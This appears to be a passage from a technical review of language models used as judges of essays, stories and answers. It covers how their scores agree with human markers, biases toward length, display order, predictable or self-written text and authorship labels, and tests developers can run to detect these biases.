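In an older study of UK psychology degrees, correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory courses. The models' correlations were within that range at Cambridge and below it elsewhere. The comparison is loose, because it involves different students and markers, and none of the 761 assignments had two independent marks.

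The range of quality doesn't explain why the models did best at Cambridge. GPT-5.4 scored 0.67 there. Adjusting that figure for the range of marks gives an expected 0.58 at Nottingham, where marks were closer together, and 0.75 at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were further apart. The actual figures were 0.43 and 0.34, so something else about the assignments, the students' writing or the marking must differ. One possible cause is uneven marking, since the assignments came from 50 courses. If some courses have stricter markers than others, the overall order of marks partly reflects that strictness, which no judge could predict from the essays.

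The best prompt also differed by model and university. Giving the models the full marking scheme helped none of them on average, and it increased Gemini's typical error by 1.26 points. The review of 65 studies, by contrast, found that agreement tended to be better when the prompt included a detailed marking scheme and examples. Some of the apparent differences between universities may be due to chance, because one university had only 27 assignments for comparing prompts.

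All three models bunched their marks together. When two assignments were 10 points apart in the official marks, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. Some bunching is inevitable because an unusually high or low official mark is partly luck, but that explains only part of the models' bunching. A second human marker whose marks were equally spread out and had a correlation of 0.6 with the first's would put the same two assignments 6 points apart on average. Bunching moves students across the boundaries between degree classes, even though it doesn't by itself change the order of the assignments. Assignments that people had given first-class marks got about 12 points less from the models.

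At Cambridge, the average of the three models' marks had a correlation of 0.68 with the official marks, hardly better than GPT-5.4 alone. The models agreed closely with one another (alpha of 0.77), and all three were above or all three below the official mark on 63% of assignments, compared with 19% if their errors had been independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share the same errors, but some of the errors may be in the human marks. If a tired marker gives a good essay 55, three models that correctly give it 65 will all appear too generous. Only a second, independent human mark could distinguish between the two explanations.

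### Penalties for informal and non-native English

A judge whose scores correlate fairly well with human scores overall can still rank one group of students too low. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 20 essay questions, 20 mathematics questions and 20 programming tasks. They then rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, trying to keep the content the same each time. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to ignore grammar, style and informal or non-standard English.

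| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The researchers scored the essays' content from 7 to 10, so Llama's penalty for informal language was nearly two thirds of the gap between their best and worst scores. In a class where some students write informally, a penalty of that size could reorder much of the ranking. Mathematics and programming answers lost few or no points, probably because a model can check an answer such as x = 4 however the student phrases it.

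Jadhav and colleagues did not have teachers rate the rewritten essays. Slang can make an argument vaguer as well as less formal, and teachers might also have marked the informal versions down. The results therefore show that telling the models to ignore style was not enough, but they do not show that the models were harsher than people would have been. A school can check whether a model is harsher on its own essays by using the test for machine-text bias, with essays by native and non-native speakers in place of human and machine texts. Whether a penalty is unfair depends on the marking scheme. For example, formal style may legitimately earn marks in an English exam but not in a history exam.

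### Literary and professional prose

Literary writing seems harder for models to rank than student essays. The judge in the short-story experiment by Tutone and colleagues had taus of only 0.01 to 0.31 with readers on human stories. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, assembled a larger test, the Writing Quality Benchmark, from five datasets with 4,729 comparisons between two texts. Guessing would get half of them right. They report that leading models barely beat that, but most of the comparisons involve machine-written text. Only one dataset compares human writing with human writing:

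| Judge | All five datasets | Human passage or machine version | Published author or student imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 7.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 54.3% | 39.5% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0% | 31.5% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 51.7% | 25.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 64.3% | 67.7% | 67.5% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 65.0% | 100.0% | 47.3% |
| Best specially trained model | 74.3% | 99.8% | 67.3% |

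GPT-4o's poor overall result comes largely from the middle column, where it nearly always preferred a machine-written version to the original passage from *The New Yorker*. The paper's most striking example shows the same preference for machine-written text. A language model compared a paragraph by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, with its own version of the scene, in which a waitress looks down on the narrator and her father at a restaurant. The model preferred its own version, which states that this was the moment social class became visible, and praised that version's emotional depth. The example doesn't show whether the model could tell Ernaux from a weaker human writer.

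Only the last column bears on ranking human text. In that dataset, students on creative writing courses imitated passages by award-winning authors such as Zadie Smith and Haruki Murakami. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than guessing, but o1, o3 and GPT-4o with five examples chose the published author's passage about two thirds of the time. With 150 pairs, the margin of error is around 7 or 8 percentage points, so those three results are indistinguishable but clearly better than chance.

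A score of two thirds may overstate or understate the models' ability. Nobody rated these pairs, and the test always counts the published author's version as the better one. A student may occasionally have written the better passage, and a judge that correctly prefers it is marked wrong. A model may also have read the originals in training and recognised them, which would raise its score. Both texts in each pair come from capable writers, so they differ little in quality, and a judge that fails this test might still be able to tell a good short story from a bad one.

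Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained their own judges, called reward models because developers can use their scores to train other models or select among their outputs. They trained the judges on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs, each edited by a professional writer. The edited version counted as better than the draft, and both had quality scores from 1 to 10. The best judge, based on ModernBERT, a far smaller model than GPT-4o, was right in 74.3% of comparisons across the five datasets.

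Learning how editors repair clichés in machine-written text seems to have helped the judge little in ranking human writing. On published authors and their imitators, the trained judge did no better than o1. Its near-perfect score in the middle column could come from recognising machine-written text, since the Pangram detector, which isn't designed to assess quality, scored 100%.

Better evidence for the trained judge comes from nine experienced writers who ranked drafts and edited versions of machine-written texts. When the judge's scores for two versions differed by more than a point, the writers also preferred the higher-scoring version 72.2% of the time. But the researchers had to add 180 human-written paragraphs to the judge's training to make it score human writing properly. They gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every paragraph by a published student a 7.5. The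 retrained judge then scored other passages by award-winning authors above those by language models. Its training had partly taught it to do this, so the result is weak evidence that it had learned to assess quality.

### When editors disagree about "slop"

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) studied the cruder judgement of whether a text is "slop", a term for the generic, low-value writing associated with AI. Three professional copy-editors labelled news articles, some by people and some by models, and short answers to search queries. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini were given the same guide as the editors, but agreed with the editors' labels about as often as expected by chance (kappas between −0.01 and 0.03). The editors labelled about a third of the texts as slop, while the models labelled 3–8%.

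The models' kappas were near zero, but kappas between pairs of editors were just −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, so we can conclude little about the models from this result.

The editors agreed more on which passages were at fault, with 64–80% of one editor's highlighted passages overlapping another's. GPT-5 did badly at finding these passages. Only about 14% of the characters it highlighted were ones the editors had marked, though counting characters is stricter than counting overlapping passages. When Shaib and colleagues asked about one type of fault at a time, GPT-5 found faults in 80% of articles and the editors in 82%. The researchers take this as broad agreement about which articles have problems. But the editors found faults in 81% of the articles GPT-5 flagged, about the same as if it had flagged articles at random.

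### Where ranking works and where it fails

The clearest difference is whether the human raters agree with each other. In JUDGE-BENCH, every model's ratings of how engaging a chatbot's reply was had a low correlation with people's ratings. In one of the two datasets with these ratings, the human raters barely agreed with each other (alpha = 0.08). Better prompts or newer models can't make up for such low agreement.

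A judge's ratings also tend to agree more with people's when it can check the answer. GPT-4o's graded ratings had a correlation with people's of 0.82 for step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, but only 0.57 for solutions to common-sense questions about everyday situations. Those solutions were machine-written, but the style penalties suggest that the same is true of human-written text, since the penalties were large for essays and almost absent for mathematics and programming.

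A judge is also more likely to rank texts correctly when the better ones look better on the surface. JUDGE-BENCH includes pairs of answers in which only one follows the user's instructions. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84, which corresponds to choosing correctly about 92% of the time if each answer was equally likely to be right. On pairs designed so that the wrong answer looked attractive, its kappa fell to 0.58, or about 79%. For the smaller Mixtral 8x7B, kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.06, which is close to guessing.

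In much school writing, fluent sentences and sound arguments go together, so a judge that rewards fluency will often rank essays correctly for the wrong reason. Literary prose can be good because it is plain or odd, or because it leaves things unsaid, and rewarding fluency then leads the judge to misrank it. To check whether a judge relies on fluency, a developer can select the essays that teachers rated highly despite clumsy English and those they rated poorly despite polished English. If the judge's scores correlate well with the teachers' over the whole sample but the correlation is near zero or negative among these essays, the judge is mostly ranking polish.

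## Finding out why the judge prefers one text to another

A developer who finds a bias in a judge has to find its cause, because the remedy depends on the cause. Matching the texts for length helps if the judge rewards long texts, but not if it rewards familiar wording. Switching to a model from another company helps if the judge favours its own writing, but may not if all models favour machine-written text. Length and display order are the easiest causes to test. The evidence on familiar wording is mixed, and much of the self-preference that early studies reported disappears under better controls.

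### Length and display order

Model judges often rate longer texts higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after controlling for which model wrote it and its position in the list.

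Longer medical answers may be more complete, so preferring them doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), whom Ansari and colleagues cite, found better evidence of error in an experiment. Some judges still gave long clinical answers high scores when the answers were paired with unrelated questions.

Not every judge favours long texts. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked small open models which of two very short stories was better. Doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by about 12 percentage points when the final version of Zephyr judged, and lowered it by about 11 when the final version of OLMo-2 did, assuming the paper's length measure uses natural logarithms.

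A developer who has already measured machine-text bias can test for a length effect with the same data. As before, let d be the judge's score for a text minus the people's average score. Then fit

d = a + b·log₂(length) + c·M

where M is 1 for machine-written texts and 0 for human-written ones. Without the length term, c is the machine-text bias. With it, b is the extra credit the judge gives for each doubling of length, beyond what people give, and c is the bias that remains between texts of equal length. If every machine text is longer than every human text, the regression can't reliably separate the two effects. A more direct test is to pad 30 texts with sentences that repeat what they already say. If the judge's scores rise and people's do not, the judge is rewarding length itself.

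The order in which two texts are shown can change which one a model prefers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that swapping the order of two news summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open-weight models compared one another's answers to 194 prompts, and 55.4% of choices changed with the order.

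Awuni and colleagues point out that 50% is a useful threshold. Suppose a judge has a stable preference but makes random errors, choosing its preferred text with probability p each time. The chance that its two verdicts differ is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A higher rate therefore suggests that position is affecting the verdicts. If a judge ignores content and picks the first text with probability q, its choice changes with probability

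q² + (1 − q)²

Google's Gemma 2 changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs when the order of the texts was swapped, which fits a judge that picks the first text 88% of the time. A rate below 50% could come from random error, a weaker tendency to pick by position, or both.

### Familiar wording

Another possible cause is that judges give higher scores to text they find easy to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

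perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading everything before it.

Suppose a story begins "The detective lit", and each of the next three words is one token. For "a cigarette and", a model might give probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.16, so the perplexity is 0.16^(−1/3), or about 1.8. For "a birthday candle", the probabilities might be 0.8, 0.005 and 0.25. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The birthday candle is arguably the better opening, but a judge that rewards low perplexity would rate it lower.

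Language models write by choosing fairly likely tokens, so their text tends to be predictable to other models too. A judge that prefers low-perplexity text could therefore favor both its own writing and machine text in general. This might explain the bias toward machine text that Tutone and colleagues found in short stories.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed that a judge favours its own writing because that writing is familiar, and would favour equally familiar writing by another model just as much. The study used 33,000 conversations in which people had voted between two chatbots' answers. It grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six judges in the main analysis favoured the more predictable answer more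 strongly than people did. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself.

Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference of the eight models in the study, so they could not test whether predictability explains its preference. Predictable answers may also differ from others in format or tone, and either could be why the judge prefers them.

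Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the cause. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, a judge's typical perplexity was about 2 on answers from its own model family and 4 on answers from others. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of belonging to the same family by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, because good answers may also be more predictable. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference, so perplexity accounted for only roughly 9–16% of the variation in preference. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones at the same difference in perplexity.

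To test whether the judge prefers familiar text, a developer can add the logarithm of each text's perplexity to the regression used to test for length. The probabilities this requires aren't available from many commercial judges, but a developer can approximate them with an open model. The model should receive the writing prompt before the text, but the developer should calculate perplexity over the text alone. Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored stories without their prompts, which gave short stories high perplexities because the model had too little context to predict their words. For example, the one-word story "Silence" had a perplexity of about 490.

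### Does training make judges prefer predictable writing?

Training a raw language model to act as an assistant makes its writing more predictable. If this training also taught the model to reward predictable writing, the model would be a poor judge of originality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether it does with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Each version wrote stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

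The models' stories became more predictable after assistant training. Measured by an outside model, the perplexity of Zephyr's stories fell from about 8.2 before training to 4.9 after the first stage, and OLMo-2's fell from 6.8 to between 5.7 and 5.9. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, no trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable one was as much as one percentage point stronger than the untrained version's. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of up to 2.7 points for a typical pair, or about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

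This result is compatible with the one from Wataoka and colleagues, who tested whether judges prefer predictable text more strongly than people do. Nik Khah and Bahreini's newer study tested whether training strengthens a preference for such text. In it, OLMo-2 leaned slightly towards predictable stories even before assistant training. The study has no human ratings to show whether that was excessive, and no judge read stories written by a model from its own family.

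The two researchers also tried to create pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. Making the model choose words more randomly lowered predictability but also produced stories that contradicted themselves. In one, a river on a map "hasn't existed for centuries" and a paragraph later has apparently been erased. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing how each story had been produced, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge with the same preference might be choosing stories for their coherence rather than their predictability.

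Training had a much clearer effect on the word "creative". Before using each judge, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether it preferred a story to the same words in random order:

| Judge | Chose the intact story when asked which was "more creative" | Chose the intact story when asked which was "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 before assistant training | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, three trained versions | 47–48% | 97–98% |
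| Zephyr before assistant training | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after imitating example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after also learning from ranked answers | 40% | 98% |

The OLMo-2 versions mostly defaulted to picking the first text, but Zephyr's first trained version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Larger models may not have this problem, but a developer can easily check by scrambling 60 texts and testing every criterion in the prompt, since a judge that passes on one criterion can fail on another.

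### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that a judge favours its own writing because it recognises the writing as its own. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. When the models compared summaries in pairs, all three favoured their own, most strongly when the other summary was written by a human. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles raised their accuracy at this task above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

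That pattern is suggestive, but recognition may not be what causes the higher scores. Low perplexity could both help a model identify its own text and lead it to score that text highly. The training may have strengthened the model's response to features that affect both tasks. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation alone doesn't prove their hypothesis.

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues also counts against explicit recognition as the main cause. If judges favoured answers because they knew they had written them, naming the authors should have increased the effect, but it slightly reduced the effect instead. A developer can test recognition by asking the judge, in separate requests, which of two texts is better and which one it wrote. If the judge favours its own text just as often when it misidentifies the author, recognition is not the cause.

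### When ordinary errors look like self-preference

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent cases of self-preference are ordinary mistakes. A model that can't solve a mathematics problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong solution half the time, and earlier studies could count those choices as self-preference.

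To separate the two, Roytburg and colleagues took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement than its own answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

Models varied widely around the average. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but only 0.3 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. The newer and larger Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than other models' wrong answers. Ordinary error explains nearly all the apparent self-preference of the smaller model, but not that of the larger one.

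The control reversed the original result on news summaries. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries, because the replacements came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They could have been much better than GPT-4's summaries and still have lost to the same rival.

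Errors by people can have the same effect. Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference as the difference between two rates. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, a difference of 52 percentage points.

But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose that it was really better in 95%, and that voters picked the better answer 92% of the time. GPT-4's answer would then get about 88% of the votes. A perfect judge would agree with almost all of those votes, but with only 38% of the votes for the other answer, because most votes for the other answer would be mistakes. Its self-preference score would be 0.62, higher than GPT-4's. Several careful votes per pair would largely remove this problem.

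### Why studies of self-preference disagree

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three were close to neutral. They used pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. A judge's choice of its own answer counted only if it made that choice in both display orders. The researchers then subtracted, as a baseline, how often the judge consistently chose a designated answer when neither was its own.

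Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against 42.2%. Llama 3.2 3B had 0.7% on both measures because almost all its choices changed with the order of the answers, so a score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Only 13 of the 20 models could reliably identify the better answer when the difference was obvious. Of those, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly marked themselves down, and three were roughly neutral.

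The baseline is meant to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but it does so only partly. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so a preference for the longer answer cancels out on average. It does not cancel out when one of the answers is the judge's own. A judge that prefers long answers would appear to favour its own answers if it writes long ones, and to mark them down if it writes short ones. Some of the 17 non-neutral results may therefore reflect the judge's preferences in length or style.

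Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This comparison cancels out any preference that all the judges share. A small part of the gap arises because each judge pushes the other answers down when it moves its own up, so an average boost of 1.07 places is enough to produce a gap of 1.22. The gap was just as large without the scoring rubric (1.26 places on 100 questions), so the rubric was not the cause, although for one judge the gap was no longer clearly above zero.

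Random error could explain the smallest bias toward a judge's own answers, but not the largest. A judge that ranks eight answers at random places its own 4.5th on average. The other judges ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers about 7th, so random errors by Qwen would have moved them up and could account for its bias of 0.32 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. The other judges ranked Sol's answers about 4.7th, so random errors by Sol would have moved them up by only about 0.2 places, but Sol ranked them about 1.7th.

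The choice of measure matters even within this study. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on the five-point rubric. This can happen when a judge gives low scores to every answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above the competing answers 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also usually rated it among the best.

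Awuni and colleagues found a similar problem in the usual way of measuring favouritism towards a model family. Qwen 2.5 gave its own family's answers 16 points more support than it gave the others, while Yi 1.5 gave its own slightly less. But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers well and Yi's poorly. Each family gave its own answers 7.6 points more support than the other judges gave them.

| Study | What the judge's verdict on its own text is compared with | Result |
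|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | People's votes on the same pairs | Large self-preference in GPT-4, little or none in several others |
| Roytburg and colleagues | The same judge's verdicts on other models' inferior answers | About a tenth of the effect remains on average, more in some large models |
| Yang and colleagues | The same judge's verdicts on other models' answers of similar quality | Eight models favour themselves, nine mark themselves down |
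| Awuni and colleagues | Other judges' verdicts on the same answers | All four families favour their own |
| Ansari and colleagues | Other judges' rankings of the same answers | All eight models favour themselves |

These methods can explain much of the conflict. The two studies that compare different judges on the same answers find self-preference in every model or family. The two that compare one judge's verdicts on different answers get mixed results, because differences in quality, length or style can hide self-preference or be mistaken for it. The models and tasks also differ, so method may not be the whole explanation.

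Even the better-controlled comparisons don't show that a judge is wrong to favour its own answer, because a model may write and judge by the same standards, and those standards may be good. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed the physician ratings that could settle this for the medical answers.

### A preference for any machine-written text

Comparing LLM judges with one another can't reveal a bias that they all share. If every judge overrates machine-written text by one point, the comparison will show no difference. To separate a shared bias toward machine-written text from self-preference, a developer needs human ratings of three groups of texts: those written by people, by models in the judge's own family, and by unrelated models. Suppose the judge scores human texts as people do, but overrates unrelated models' texts by 0.5 points and its own family's by 0.7. The general bias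 toward machine-written text is 0.5, and self-preference adds 0.2. Switching to a judge from another family might remove the 0.2 but would probably leave most of the 0.5.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that judges prefer machine-written text to human-written text even when another model wrote it. Five models summarised articles from a how-to website and a news collection, and nine models compared these summaries with human ones, making over 94,000 judgments. The human summaries were all 95 to 105 words long, and the models were prompted to write about 100. Judges saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the judge chose the same summary both times.

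The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but the smallest judge, the preference for the machine summary grew as it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. This held even for summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 favoured these summaries to a similar degree. Self-preference can't explain Mistral's choices, because Mistral belongs to a different model family from Gemma, and the summaries' similar lengths make a length effect unlikely.

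Unsurprisingly, position decided more of the verdicts when the two summaries were nearly identical, because the judge had little to choose between. As the summaries become more different, any judge should choose a clear winner more often. A judge with no general preference should then choose both more human summaries and more machine summaries, but these judges did not.

Fang and colleagues did not ask people which summaries were better, so some of the preference may have been justified. They also did not measure perplexity. Machine summaries that share little wording with the human version may use more phrasing to which language models assign high probability, or they may cover different parts of the article. To tell these explanations apart, a developer could take pairs with little shared wording, have people rate both summaries without knowing their source, and add perplexity to the regression.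 If the machine-text bias then shrinks to near zero, high-probability phrasing is a likely explanation, but if it barely changes, the judge is probably responding to something else in the text.

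## Hiding the author from the judge

Telling a judge who wrote a text can change its scores. Models tend to choose a text more often when a label attributes it to a person, and less often when the label attributes it to a model. Blind rating prevents this by withholding information about the author from both the human judges and the model judge. Labels and file names are easy to remove, but the writing itself is harder to disguise, because the newest models can tell machine-written text from human-written text about as well as specialist detectors.

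### What to remove

The judge should receive only the task, the criteria and the plain text, without names, bylines, dates or statements about the source. A date can show that a person wrote the text, since ChatGPT can't have written an essay dated 2019. File names should also be removed, because a grading program may pass them to the model without the developer noticing. Machine-written texts sometimes keep an opening line addressed to the user, such as "Here is your revised essay", which should be removed too.

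Formatting can also reveal the source. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to name the company behind a machine-written text and explain their answer. The models associated Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, Claude with spaces around dashes, and GPT with curly quotation marks. A short script can give every text the same quotation marks and dashes, and remove headings and bold type unless layout is one of the criteria.

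Some clues to who wrote a text are part of its content. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of an academic review 80% of the time when the reviewer had cited their own papers, compared with 17% when they had not. A developer can replace such citations with a neutral placeholder, but the human raters should then read the same edited version as the judge.

### One story told thirty ways

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo* (first released as *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*), measured how much authorship labels affect judges' choices. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in each style. 556 people and 13 models chose which version better matched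 the style. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw reversed labels, with GPT-4's version attributed to Queneau.

In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote versions in all 30 styles, and each judged Queneau's versions against those by all 14. The table shows how often the judges chose the machine-written version:

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Effect of reversing the labels |
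|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, all models' versions | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The labels affected the models about two and a half times as much as they affected people. Haverals and Martin also report Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

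h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The effect size was 0.28 for people and 0.70 for the 13 models together. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Every model's effect was larger than the people's, ranging from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4. The effect was about as large with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and even when the label credited "an award-winning AI", so the models probably weren't just responding to a famous name.

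In one exercise, an authorship label caused a plain mistake, though a label could be useful evidence about a text. The exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 cases when it was correctly labelled and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as written by a person. People chose it less often under the false label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 under the correct one.

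### Reasons that leave out the label

The reasons a judge gives for its choice don't reveal the influence of a label. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of stories, all written by people. A sentence after each pair attributed the two texts to different sources, such as a human author and a language model. They then swapped the attributions and ran each judge again.

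When the judges compared stories, moving the "human" label from the second text to the first raised GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first from 62% to 78%, and Gemini's from 61% to 83%. GPT-4o also favored answers with later dates. It chose the first answer 42% of the time when the prompt dated it to 1950 and the second to 2025, and 72% of the time when the dates were reversed. The judges' reasons cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label or a date.

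Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The preference for "human" over "language model" is clear for stories, but other parts of the ranking are less certain. Only GPT-4o was tested with the "expert" label, and only on answers to questions. There the label had an effect of 18 points relative to "unknown", compared with 7 for "human". The preference for "language model" over "unknown" was only 4 or 5 points in each test, a net change of four or five verdicts in 100 pairs. That could be chance even if every change went in the same direction (p = 0.125 or 0.06).

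Haverals and Martin found that models' reasons also changed to fit the label. For example, GPT-4o Mini praised the phonetic spellings in Queneau's Cockney version as lively, but called the same version exaggerated and hard to follow when the labels were reversed. Reversing the labels changed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 pairs of verdicts on identical texts. In 96% of those cases, at least one criterion, such as vocabulary or obedience to a rule, switched from supporting one text to supporting the other.

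### Testing for leaks

Because the judge's reasons don't reveal leaks, a developer has to test for them by sending the judge the same text repeatedly and changing only the suspected clue. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested file names this way, giving four of his own unpublished documents names such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_ChatGPT". Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rated each document's writing from 0 to 10, 152 times under each name.

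The average effects were small. Compared with a neutral name or Popov's own, an AI model's name lowered Sol's scores by 0.09 points and Argon's by 0.20, and raised Sonnet's by 0.12. But some individual documents gained or lost much more. When the file name credited Claude instead of a rival model, Sonnet scored one document 0.75 points higher and another 0.56 points lower. Those effects largely cancel in an average.

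A leak test should therefore report how much the effect varies between texts as well as its average. For each text, let D be the difference between its average scores under two labels, with m requests for each. If s is the standard deviation of repeated scores under the same label, randomness alone gives D a variance of 2s²/m. The variance that comes from texts responding differently to the label is then

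τ² = Var(D) − 2s²/m

With s = 0.3 and 12 requests per label, randomness alone would give D a standard deviation of 0.12. If the observed standard deviation is 0.30, τ is about 0.27. Even if the average effect were zero, the label would then change the scores of roughly a third of the texts by more than 0.27 points.

The test should also send the text to the judge as in actual use. When Popov put the file name in the prompt, Sonnet gave one document 3.56 under a neutral name and 4.25 under Claude's. In a small follow-up that uploaded the files instead, the scores were 4.77 and 4.49, respectively.

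Labels don't affect every judgement. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People rated the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when they were labelled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labelled as AI-written. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label. The models may have been steadier because logic is easier to check than style, or because they rated one comment at a time. Popov's judges also gave single ratings and showed small average effects, while the large effects come from side-by-side comparisons. That fits the earlier finding that irrelevant features change side-by-side verdicts more often than single ratings, although the studies also used different models and tasks.

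### Preferring human labels and machine-written text

These results are consistent with the evidence that judges favour machine-written text, because the label and the text can affect a judge in opposite directions. The 14 models in the second Queneau experiment chose the machine-written version 54.5% of the time without labels and 39.9% of the time with correct labels. Averaging the results for correct and reversed labels roughly cancels the effect of the label and gives 52.8%, close to the figure without labels. The models slightly preferred the machine-written versions, but correct labels outweighed that preference.

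Human readers can show both effects too, as they did with the ChatGPT stories described earlier. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found the same pattern for written advice.

A test that leaves the labels in can therefore hide a bias towards machine-written text. A developer who gave these 14 models correctly labelled texts would conclude that they preferred human writing, and might then use them on unlabelled essays, where they prefer machine-written text.

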